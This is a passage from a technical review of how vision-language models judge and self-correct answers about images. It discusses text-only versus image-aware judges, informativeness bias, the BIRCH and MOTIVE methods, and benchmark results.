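Here s is the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer. The term e_T measures how strongly the text favours its answer. The corresponding term for the image, e_V, is negative when the image favours the other answer. The prior π₀ is the model's preference before it sees the text or image, and β_T and β_V are the weights it gives to text and image.

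In the umbrella chart, suppose the written claim of 60 contributes +2, the association between sales and high numbers contributes +0.5, and a clear image of the bar contributes −3, with both weights at 1. The total is −0.5, which gives the false reading a probability of 38%, so the judge prefers 40. If the bar is small or blurred, the image might contribute only −1.5, which raises the total to +1 and the probability of the false reading to 73%. Giving the image 20% more weight than the text lowers that probability only to 67%. Without the image, the total is +2.5 and the probability is 92%.

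Barua and colleagues fitted the formula's weights on cases where they had blurred the image or scrambled the text, then used it to predict the models' preferences in cases where they had done both. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three of the models and 69% for the fourth. On scanned documents, even slight blurring switched one model's preference from the image to the text. A judge with no general preference for text may therefore still follow a false claim because the visual evidence is faint.

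Models differ in whether they favour the text or the image when the two conflict. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that VLMs often favoured text that contradicted the image, open models more so than commercial ones. But *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) found two models that leaned towards the text and two that leaned towards the image. When the researchers swapped the answers that the text and the image supported, the models gave the same answer in 28% to 41% of the pairs. They were following neither source in those cases, and a test with only one version of each conflict would have mistaken some of these cases for trust in the text.

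One remedy is to ask the judge an independent question, such as how tall the March bar is, without telling it what the solution says. The solution's claim then can't influence the judge's answer, but Jin and colleagues' 79.0% result shows that the judge can still make the same misreading on its own.

### Measurements and long calculations

Even a judge that looks at the image without bias may be unable to describe it precisely enough. Suppose the vertical axis of the umbrella chart runs from 0 to 100 over 320 pixels. In an encoder like that of Qwen3.8, where each visual token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, one token spans ten umbrellas on the axis. To tell a bar at 42 from one at 45, the model has to turn detail from inside a single token into a number. A program that finds the top edge of the bar and the marks on the axis can distinguish the two heights by measuring pixels.

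Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *VisionThink* how much precise reading depends on image detail. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B smaller versions of its test images, which left it with a quarter of the visual tokens. Its score on questions about charts fell from 79.8 to 62.9, while its score on questions about everyday scenes hardly changed (68.6 to 68.8). A judge could therefore be reliable when checking whether a photograph contains a car but not when checking the height of a bar in a chart image of the same size.

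The text of a long calculation contains everything needed to check it, but a model working in words can still make mistakes. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. Running the calculation as code avoids these mistakes. Liu and colleagues want tools for both measurement and calculation, but for current leading models the case for measurement tools is stronger, since Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely made pure arithmetic mistakes in *DataVista*.

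### Evidence in favour of text-based judging

Some text-based judges work very well, and two cases may look like counterexamples to the limit.

The judge that scores answers during VisionThink's training is a text model that receives the question, the gold answer and the policy's answer, but not the image. It returns 1 if the two answers match in meaning and 0 if they don't. In a human review of 1,000 of its verdicts, the researchers found no misjudgments. A judge with a true error rate of 0.3% would make no mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen cases only about 5% of the time, so this judge's true error rate is probably below 0.3%.

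This judge also corrects faults in simpler scoring rules. In one example, a question asks for the gap between two percentages in a chart, and the gold answer is 47. The standard scoring program for these questions rejects "47%" because it converts it to 0.47, and accepts 46 because it is within 5% of the gold answer. A text model can recognise that "47%" is correct and 46 is not. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 130,000 questions with rewards from such a judge and reported significant improvement over the original model.

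Like Garre and colleagues, VisionThink treats the missing image as an advantage. When the text includes the gold answer, the probability that an answer is correct is close to 0 or 1, so max(p, 1 − p) is close to 1 and the limit no longer matters. The information about the image came from whoever wrote the gold answer.

In Jin and colleagues' study, having the gold answer helped models judge medical answers far more than having the image did. The researchers identified wrong answers with a text model that compared each answer with the gold answer and never saw the image. A human expert agreed with it on 98 of 100 answers. The VLMs that had the image but no gold answer accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

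But this method can't be used on questions without a single correct answer, where self-judging would be most useful. VisionThink removed such questions, including requests to describe an image or write an essay. The judge also scores only the final answer, so a model that misreads the image but still reaches the right answer earns the full reward.

The other case is a judge that learned from text. *FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,000 written evaluations of text answers, each with its reasoning and none with images. On VL-RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses about an image, the model's score rose from 36.3 to 48.6. LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained on 113,000 evaluations involving images, scored 43.7.

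This is good evidence that a model can learn to evaluate from text alone and apply the skill to images. It learns to compare responses on criteria such as correctness, completeness and consistency, and to give its reasons before its verdict. A version that gave the verdict first scored only 39.3. Scores rose most on reasoning questions, from 48.2 to 62.9.

FLEX-Judge doesn't contradict the limit because it receives the image when it judges. The limit applies to the information a judge has when it gives its verdict, not to its training data. The model's overall score was still no better than the roughly 50 expected from choosing at random between two responses, while GPT-4o scored 65.8. The model scored 43.4 on detecting hallucinations.

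As Ko and colleagues added more text training examples, the judge model's performance on text kept improving, but its performance on images eventually declined. They attribute the decline to the model forgetting some of its ability to process images. A developer who tested the judge only on text would think it was getting better.

### Which steps text can check

Text alone can verify a step only when the words available to the judge are enough to determine whether the step is true. The table sorts the common types of step, using the umbrella question for examples and assuming no gold answer for the individual steps.

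| Type of step | Example | What text can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 60 × 5 = 300 | Whether it is correct, though code is safer for long calculations |
| Inference from stated facts | If 60 umbrellas sold at 5 dollars each, the shop took 300 dollars | Whether the conclusion follows, but not whether the facts are true |
| Use of the question | Each umbrella cost 5 dollars | Whether the solution uses the given price and answers what was asked |
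| General knowledge | Revenue is price times quantity | Whether the rule is correct, if the judge knows it |
| Consistency between steps | The March bar reads 60 in one line and 40 in another | That at least one reading is false, but not which |
| Reading, count, colour or position | The March bar reads 60 | Only how plausible it is |
| Link between image and label | The third bar is March | Only how plausible it is |
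| Claim of absence | No other month has a higher bar | Only how plausible it is, even with a description, unless the description is complete |
| Application of a rule to a figure | These two lines are parallel, so the angles are equal | Whether the rule is correct, but not whether the lines are parallel |

A judge can often tell from the text that an argument has skipped a step, but it has to look for the gap. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on flawed reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest flaw to detect. The models caught 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, wrongly flagging 20% of sound arguments in both cases. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they caught 90% but flagged half of the sound arguments. If the solution leaves out a necessary fact from the image, such as a footnote saying that the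 chart counts umbrellas in hundreds, the text may give no sign of the omission.

Solutions often combine several types of claim in one sentence. "The shop took 60 × 5 = 300 dollars in March" contains a calculation, a price from the question and a value read from the bar. A text judge that gives the whole sentence one score will tend to approve it, since two of its three parts are correct and the other is plausible. If the judge splits the sentence into its parts, it can approve the calculation and the price, and leave the value from the bar to be checked against the image.

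Even a perfect text check can approve many solutions that contain false readings. Suppose a solution depends on three readings, each correct 90% of the time and independent of the others. If a text judge catches every faulty calculation and inference but has no information about whether the readings are correct, 27% of the solutions it approves will contain at least one false reading.

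## Do models use the image when they judge answers?

A judge that receives the image can do better than a text-only judge only if the image affects its verdicts. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect by withholding the image from judges that compare two answers from other models and measuring how far their accuracy fell.

### Accuracy with and without the image

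Each test case consists of an image, a question about it and two answers, one of which human annotators preferred. The judge picks an answer and is right if it agrees with the annotators, so guessing gives 50%. The Image Reliance Score (IRS) is the difference the image makes to accuracy:

$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

The researchers used two benchmarks. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 comparisons, with questions that come from 14 datasets and range from captions to mathematics. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 comparisons and includes only those on which several small models had made mistakes.

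| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With | IRS | VL-RewardBench, without image | With | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |
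| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |

Including the image raised judges' scores by about four points at most, and two judges scored slightly lower with it on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Differences of a point or two between judges on VL-RewardBench mean little, because each accuracy there has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

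The differences look larger after a correction for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) proposes one for models that answer questions:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. On two benchmarks, a small model's accuracy without the image was 83% and 85% of its accuracy with it, so the benchmarks looked alike. After correcting for guessing, the figures were 27% and 66%.

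By the same formula, with c at 50%, GPT-4o kept 94% of its advantage over guessing when it judged answers in MLLM-as-a-Judge without the images, and 71% on VL-RewardBench. The images therefore contributed only about 6% of its advantage on the first benchmark, but about 29% on the second.

### The preference for informative answers

Zou and colleagues attribute the low scores to informativeness bias, a tendency to choose the more informative answer even when it is wrong. An informative answer adds explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. Suppose one answer to the umbrella question is "200 dollars" and another is "The March bar reads 60, and 60 times 5 is 300 dollars, which is a good result for a sale month." The second answer is more informative, and a reader without the chart would probably prefer it.

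The researchers had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. Human annotators agreed with its choice in 91% of a sample from one benchmark and 94% of a sample from the other. The researchers then split the pairs into two sets and compared the judges' accuracy on them:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{informative answer better}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{informative answer worse}}$$

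On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right in 85.3% of the pairs where annotators preferred the more informative answer, but in only 26.3% of the pairs where they preferred the less informative one. Its bias, the difference between these two figures, was 59.0 points. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B had a bias of 52.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of 40.6. Phi-4-multimodal, a small model, had the lowest bias, at 29.5 points.

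GPT-4o chose the right answer for only 26.3% of the pairs in the second set, which points to a systematic preference. If the pairs were just hard to judge, it would have been right about half the time.

The benchmark's overall scores hid this because the more informative answer was the worse one in only 32% of pairs. A rule that always picked the more informative answer would have scored 68%, slightly more than any of the eight judges in the study. When the researchers resampled the pairs so that the more informative answer was the worse one half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

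If a judge's only input were which answer is more informative, this rule would be its best policy, even though the rule produces the maximum bias of 100 points. A judge that also has the image could use it to find the exceptions, so the bias is a fault in that judge.

### Is it only a preference for length?

Informative answers tend to be longer, and models that judge text are known to prefer long answers. Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way, as accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was better minus accuracy on pairs where the shorter one was. GPT-4o's length bias was 32.9 points, and its informativeness bias was 59.0. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 9.9 and 40.6.

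The researchers also tried to remove the effect of length. They instructed GPT-4o to pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing but no new information, then kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than five words. Informativeness bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B.

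Length therefore explains some of the bias but not most of it. Some of the remaining 44.6 points may come from the padding, because the padded answer was usually the less informative one and a judge could reasonably mark it down for repetition.

### When a judge contradicts its own answer

The same judges could sometimes answer the question correctly on their own. In one case, a judge compared two answers to a question about a park's name. One answer was that no name was visible, while the other gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second, but when the researchers asked the same model for the park's name, it answered that the image didn't show one.

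Zou and colleagues conclude that judges favor the more informative answer even when they can identify the correct one. Their evidence is a handful of examples, which show that this happens but not how often.

The examples also allow another explanation. In one, GPT-4o judged two answers about the text at the top of the left page of an open book. It rejected the correct answer and wrote that this text was on the right page. When it answered the question itself, it placed the text on the left. So GPT-4o read the image differently when the two answers were in its context, rather than recognising the correct answer and preferring the more detailed one. False sentences similarly misled the models that Lyu and colleagues tested. Both explanations involve an evaluation hallucination, but they call for different remedies. Telling a judge to value accuracy over detail might help with a misplaced preference,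 but not with a misreading caused by the answers.

### Blind judges or easy benchmarks?

A low Image Reliance Score could mean that the judge ignores the image or that the benchmark rarely requires it. A rule based only on the text scores 68% on MLLM-as-a-Judge, which means that much of the benchmark doesn't require the image. But the judges that had the image scored no higher than this rule, even though there were 32 points left to gain. Some of those points may be unattainable because annotators' preferences are partly a matter of taste, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

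The score can also be low when the image affects many verdicts, because gains in accuracy on some pairs offset losses on others. Zou and colleagues found that the image helped more in pairs where the informative answer was wrong, and that removing it increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. Suppose a judge has an IRS of 2 on MLLM-as-a-Judge and its bias grows by 18.6 points without the image. The image must then raise its accuracy by about 15 points where the informative answer is wrong and lower it by about 4 points where the informative answer is right.

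Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, found this kind of cancellation in newer judges. They asked 13 VLMs whether phrases such as "kicked the bucket" were used literally or figuratively in 200 sentences. The correct answer depended only on the sentence, and the prompt told the judges to ignore any image. For the seven judges closest to human annotators, adding an image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 15.9% of the labels, and an image that showed the opposite meaning changed 14.7%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 10.0% and 9.1%.

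Yet across all 13 judges, agreement with the human majority was almost the same with no image (54.4%), a matching image (53.7%) and a misleading image (54.7%). When a judge gave different labels with the matching and misleading images, the label moved towards what the misleading image showed in only 37% of cases. A judge whose accuracy barely changes with the image may therefore still be responding to it, but a changed verdict doesn't prove that the judge used the image as evidence.

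Other tests depend more heavily on images. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) found that an untrained judge's accuracy fell to near chance on parts of a newer benchmark when they gave it blank or mismatched images, although some of the answers there were also images.

Training can also teach a judge to rely on text. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models trained on human preferences between answers about images. These models learned text-only shortcuts that worked on test data resembling the training data but failed on other data. For example, if annotators usually prefer the more detailed answer, a model can score well just by favoring detail.

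Some evidence suggests that VLMs' internal states contain more information about errors than their verdicts reflect. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear scorer on the internal states of Qwen3-VL without changing the model. The scorer learned to rank a web caption above an altered copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. With the 8B model, it reached 68.2% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 54.2% for judging answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them. But the scorer may have learned partly from odd wording, because some of the altered captions had shuffled clauses or endings from other captions.

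### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues tried to make judges use the image. In their method, BIRCH, the judge first rewrites both answers, correcting claims that conflict with the image and removing those it doesn't support. If an answer calls an aircraft a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show enough to identify the type, the judge might write "a commercial airliner" instead. The judge then merges the corrected answers into one text, the anchor, and compares the original answers with it.

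The anchor needs to contain the details from both answers. The researchers also tried having the judge answer the question itself and use that as the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% where the informative answer was wrong, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% where it was right, because GPT-4o rejected correct details missing from its own short answer. Overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Writing a general caption first didn't help GPT-4o either. A caption of the park might not show whether a name was visible, so the judge could still accept the invented one.

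BIRCH improved every judge on both benchmarks:

| Judge | Gain on MLLM-as-a-Judge (points) | Gain on VL-RewardBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The two older LLaVA models gained little because they often failed to identify what needed correcting, and Phi-4-multimodal had less bias to remove. Before running these tests, the researchers corrected human labels that they considered wrong. In one case, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags in a picture that clearly showed more. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from the original benchmarks, though each judge was scored against the same labels with and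 without BIRCH.

Much of the bias remained. On pairs where the informative answer was wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance. The best judge on those pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 52.0%. BIRCH also roughly doubled the time per comparison for one 8B model, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

The anchor can also contain the error it is meant to expose. One question asked how many likes a TikTok user had received. The correct answer was 5,200 million, but the more detailed answer said 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong figure into the anchor and then chose the wrong answer because it matched. In the umbrella example, a judge that misreads the March bar as 60 would wrongly change 200 dollars to 300. Even with a correct anchor, GPT-4o sometimes chose the wrong answer because it was more informative.

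In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to reason before choosing among answers, some with deliberately inserted errors, and told it to put accuracy ahead of detail. The model beat GPT-4o by 9.9% on VL-RewardBench. This supports training judges on visual errors, although the overall score doesn't show how much of the gain came from better use of the image.

### Newer benchmarks and stronger judges

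The benchmarks differ in how well they guard against judging by style. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 comparisons covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. For the knowledge and mathematics questions, the right and wrong answers come from the same model, so that differences in style matter less. Experts also checked the reasoning behind the right answers, and the researchers discarded 40% of the examples because it was flawed. In early 2025 the best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%.

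Part of that benchmark doesn't require the image. For example, some of its safety questions ask whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the right answer is always that this is unclear. Li, Fan and colleagues found that their scorer got 99.8% of these comparisons right with a 2B model and 18.7% with an 8B model, because the two versions had opposite preferences for answer length.

Its successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It contains 1,000 comparisons for each of four tasks. Three tasks involve generating or editing images, and the fourth is reasoning about images. In the reasoning task, the better response has a correct answer and reasoning in which three annotators found no major error. The other response has a wrong answer, or a correct answer with faulty reasoning.

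| Judge | Average over four tasks (%) | Reasoning task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 51.9 |

Human agreement is above 90%. In March 2026, MJ1, a small model trained as a judge, reached an average of 77.0%. In October 2026, the largest scorer from Li, Fan and colleagues reached 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o's published score. Stronger models have since replaced most of the models behind these scores, so the best current judges probably do better.

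The measurements of informativeness bias and the tests of BIRCH also used older judges. GPT-4o, which showed one of the largest biases, is barely better than chance on the newer reasoning task, while Gemini 3 Pro is right almost four times out of five. The answers in MLLM-as-a-Judge are older still and come from models such as GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5. A current judge may have a much smaller bias than 59 points.

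But newer judges have a similar weakness, because an added image, like added detail, can make a response look better supported than it is. Some responses in the reasoning task include images, such as sketches made while working on the problem. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 88.2% of the time when only the better response contained images, but just 38.9% of the time when only the worse one did. The difference was 17.9 points for Gemini 3 Pro, and its accuracy stayed well above chance in both cases.

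Judges with higher benchmark scores usually select better answers, but not always. Hu and colleagues used seven judges to pick the best of eight responses on four other benchmarks, and found correlations above 0.8 between a judge's score and the quality of its selections. When GPT-5 chose among GPT-4o's responses, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of reasoning problems rose from 32% to 45%.

Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relationship among their scorers, which were much closer to one another in ability. Two of them scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the first Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0% and 78.4% on the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench. Another version learned from pairs of a model's own outputs, one that had passed an automatic check and one that had failed. About 70% of the pairs were right and wrong answers to questions, and the rest included captions that a program had checked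 for absent objects. This version scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, lower than the versions it replaced. But when it chose among the model's captions, the share with invented objects fell by 5.1 percentage points, while the higher-scoring versions gave no improvement.

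## Can a model find and correct its own visual mistakes?

Zou and colleagues tested judges that compared answers from other models. A self-rewarding model judges its own answers, and if it also corrects them, it has to fix the wrong ones without spoiling the right ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning often appear to do this. Partway through a solution, they write something like "Wait, I made a mistake" and start again, which researchers call an "aha moment".

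### Choosing among its own answers

*Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six small VLMs, five of them trained with reinforcement learning, recognise their own correct answers. Each model wrote four answers to each of 754 geometry questions from the GeoQA dataset, then saw all four together, with or without the image, and picked the best. The researchers compared these picks with majority voting, which involves no judging.

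| Model | Single answer | Own pick, with image | Own pick, without image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B (no reinforcement learning) | 13.8 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 |

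Three of the models did worse when they wrote four answers and picked one with the image than when they gave a single answer. The drop for VLAA-Thinker-3B is so large partly because the VLAA models tended to solve the question again when prompted to choose. Its score therefore reflects a failure to follow instructions as well as poor judgment.

On GeoQA with four answers, only two of the six models judged better without the image, although Wu and colleagues conclude that the models judge better without it. The researchers also tested the five trained models on MathVista, a set of 1,000 questions about diagrams, charts and everyday pictures. Three of the five did better without the image when choosing among four answers, and two did when choosing among eight. VLAA-Thinker-7B, which did better without the image on GeoQA, scored 65.5% with it and 58.2% without it on MathVista.

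Together, both datasets and both numbers of answers give 20 comparisons of the trained models with and without the image. The models did better without the image in ten, better with it in nine, and equally well in one, and the average difference was about 0.1 points. So overall the image neither helped nor harmed their judgment, even though the questions were about images.

The claim that voting works better has stronger support, since voting beat choosing with the image in 19 of the same 20 comparisons. The gap was smallest for the strongest model, VL-Rethinker-7B, which scored 75.0% on MathVista by choosing among four answers and 75.4% by voting.

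Voting fails when a model repeats a misreading more often than it gives the right answer. If a model answers the umbrella question with 200, 200, 300 and 250 dollars, voting selects the correct answer, 200. If it answers 300, 300, 300 and 200, voting selects the misreading, and only a check of the March bar could show that 200 is correct. A model that recognised its own misreadings should therefore do better than voting, but these models did not.

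The researchers also had another model label the answers that contained aha moments. They report no measurable benefit, though their figures are mixed. For three of the five trained models, answers with an aha moment were about 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the model's GeoQA answers overall. For the other two, they were no better or slightly worse. But in 19.5% of the cases where VL-Rethinker-7B's final answer was wrong, one of its discarded answers contained an aha moment and was correct.

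### The self-correction mirage

Revising an answer is harder than choosing one, because the model also has to produce something better. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) tested how well a model revises its answers when locating objects. The model, Qwen3-VL-4B, reads a phrase such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left" and gives the coordinates of a box around the object. A program draws this box in red on the image and returns the image to the model with an instruction to find and correct errors. The model revises twice, so it produces three boxes.

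The researchers score a box b by its overlap with the true box b\*, called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b, b^*) = \frac{\text{area}(b \cap b^*)}{\text{area}(b \cup b^*)}$$

A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. Without training in self-correction, the model's first box was correct for 79.6% of 505 test phrases, but after two revisions its box was correct for only 17.0%. The researchers then trained the model on examples of successful correction, which began with its own wrong boxes and moved step by step to the true ones. A second training stage used GRPO to reward the model for how much its last box overlapped the true one.

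| Which box counts | After training on examples (%) | After GRPO as well (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First box | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Last box | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| Box chosen by the best movement-based stopping rule | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| Box the model is most confident about | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| Box closest to the true one | 82.0 | 82.0 |

Every rule that a real system could use to choose a box did worse than keeping the first one. The bottom row shows self-correction raising accuracy by 2.4 points, but that gain depends on picking the box closest to the true one, which requires already knowing the true one. An earlier version of the paper used this measure and concluded that the method worked.

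It is easy to see why the measure misleads. Let A be the accuracy of first answers, f the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy after revision is:

$$A' = A(1-h) + (1-A)f$$

If starting accuracy (A) is 80% and the model fixes 10% of its wrong answers (f) but spoils 10% of its right ones (h), accuracy falls to 74%. To stay at 80%, it has to fix wrong answers at four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Counting the better of the original and revised answers gives 82%, because it ignores the spoiled answers. That measure can never fall below the starting accuracy, even if the revisions are random.

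Most of the apparent improvement was also of little use. It came mainly from the roughly one in five cases where the first box missed the object. In those cases, picking the closest box raised the average IoU from about 0.10 to 0.20, so most of the boxes were still wrong. When first boxes were already good, with an IoU of at least 0.75, revision made 63% of them worse after the first stage of training. GRPO cut this to 8%, largely because the model then changed its boxes less.

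Revising might still have helped if the model could have detected when to stop. The researchers asked it whether each red box was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes". This probability correlated only weakly with the IoU (about 0.22) and averaged about 0.40, although most of the boxes were correct.

In a further test, Tripathy and Krishnan replaced the model's red box with the true box before a revision. After the first stage of training, the revised box had an average IoU of 0.64, compared with 0.63 when the model saw its own box and 0.55 when it saw a deliberately wrong one. They conclude that the model doesn't read the drawn evidence. However, the test is harder than it looks because the model is usually instructed to find errors in the red box, which is misleading when the box is correct, and its text still contains its own earlier coordinates.

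These results come from one small model, 2,400 training examples and two revisions. Tripathy and Krishnan acknowledge that a separately trained verifier might do better.

### Asking the same question in five ways

Tripathy and Krishnan used a single wording for their yes-or-no question. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, show that the wording can matter a great deal. They had Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer a question, check its answer, and answer again if its verdict was "no". On VQA, a large set of questions about photographs, accuracy was 43.4% without a check and between 47.2% and 52.4% with one, depending on which of five checking prompts they used. The best prompt for VQA came fourth out of five on TableVQA, a set of questions about images of tables.

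They also had the model write and answer its own checking questions before giving a verdict. Accuracy on VQA was 51.7% with one question, 50.6% with two and 50.2% with three. On TableVQA, it was 53.7% with one question, but fell to 52.1% with two and 51.4% with three, both below the 52.8% the model scored with no check. The researchers suggest that the added questions carry over the model's original uncertainty and introduce new errors.

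Their method, MOTIVE, combines the five prompts. One asks simply whether the answer is correct, and another whether visible evidence supports it. A third has the model work backwards from the answer to the evidence it would need. The remaining two check the answer against the whole scene and look for mistakes. The reliability score is the average probability of "yes":

$$s_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_t^{(k)}$$

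Here p is the model's probability of "yes" on prompt k for its t-th answer. The model accepts an answer that scores at least 0.5. Otherwise it tries again, giving at most three answers in total. In one example, it had to find a percentage in a table. It first read from the wrong section and answered 1.39%, which scored 0.27. It then found the right section but the wrong year and answered 2.52%, which scored 0.44. Its third answer, 3.14%, was correct and scored 0.82.

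Zhu and colleagues justify averaging with a bound on the expected squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s_t-\eta_t)^2\right] \le \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Here η is the true reliability, σ² is the error variance of one prompt, ρ is the correlation between the errors of different prompts, and K is the number of prompts. With five prompts, the bound is 20% of σ² if the errors are uncorrelated, but 84% if the correlation is 0.8. The formula also assumes that each prompt gives the right estimate on average. Misreading the March bar breaks that assumption, because it makes 300 dollars look correct under all five prompts.

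Better prompts are only part of MOTIVE. During training, the researchers compare each answer with the gold answer and set a label z to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then train the model to reduce the loss for each prompt and for the average:

$$\ell(z,p) = -z\log p - (1-z)\log(1-p)$$

If an answer is wrong, the loss is about 2.3 when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.1. A smaller term penalises the squared difference between the average and the label. At the same time, GRPO trains the model's answers by rewarding a correct final answer and deducting 0.05 for each retry. MOTIVE needs gold answers to learn to check, but not when it is in use.

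The table gives averages over five datasets. A decision counts as correct if the model accepts a right answer or retries a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy without checking | With an ordinary self-check | With MOTIVE | Correct decisions, ordinary self-check | Correct decisions, MOTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.1 | 57.5 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.5 | 63.6 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 79.7 |
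| InternVL3-2B | 56.5 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 70.1 | 78.5 |

The checking itself therefore improved by 7 to 9 points, but it remained wasteful. The 3B model averaged 2.29 answers per question, out of a maximum of three, so it must have retried on most questions. It still averaged 2.14 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, even though its final accuracy there was 83%.

It is less clear that five prompts are much better than one. Zhu and colleagues compare MOTIVE with versions that use a single prompt. For the 3B model, the single-prompt scores on three datasets are identical to those from the earlier test of prompts on the untrained model. If the single-prompt versions were untrained too, the comparison mixes the benefits of more prompts and of training.

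### Measuring whether the image mattered

*VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) hides the part of the image the model relied on most and measures how much less certain the model becomes, instead of asking it to judge its own answer. The idea is that a confident answer deserves less trust if the model would have been just as confident without seeing that part.

They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many:

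$$H(y \mid v, t) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{w} p(w \mid y_{<i}, v, t)\log p(w \mid y_{<i}, v, t)$$

Here v is the image, t the question, y the answer, M the number of tokens in the answer, and w runs over every token the model could write next. The method uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word of the answer draws on each patch of the image. It hides the patches with the highest weights and calculates the entropy of the same answer again. The increase is the image-information score:

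$$\mathrm{IS}_{\text{core}} = H(y \mid v_{\text{masked}}, t) - H(y \mid v, t)$$

The final score subtracts this increase, with a weight α, from the original entropy:

$$s = H(y \mid v, t) - \alpha\,\mathrm{IS}_{\text{core}}$$

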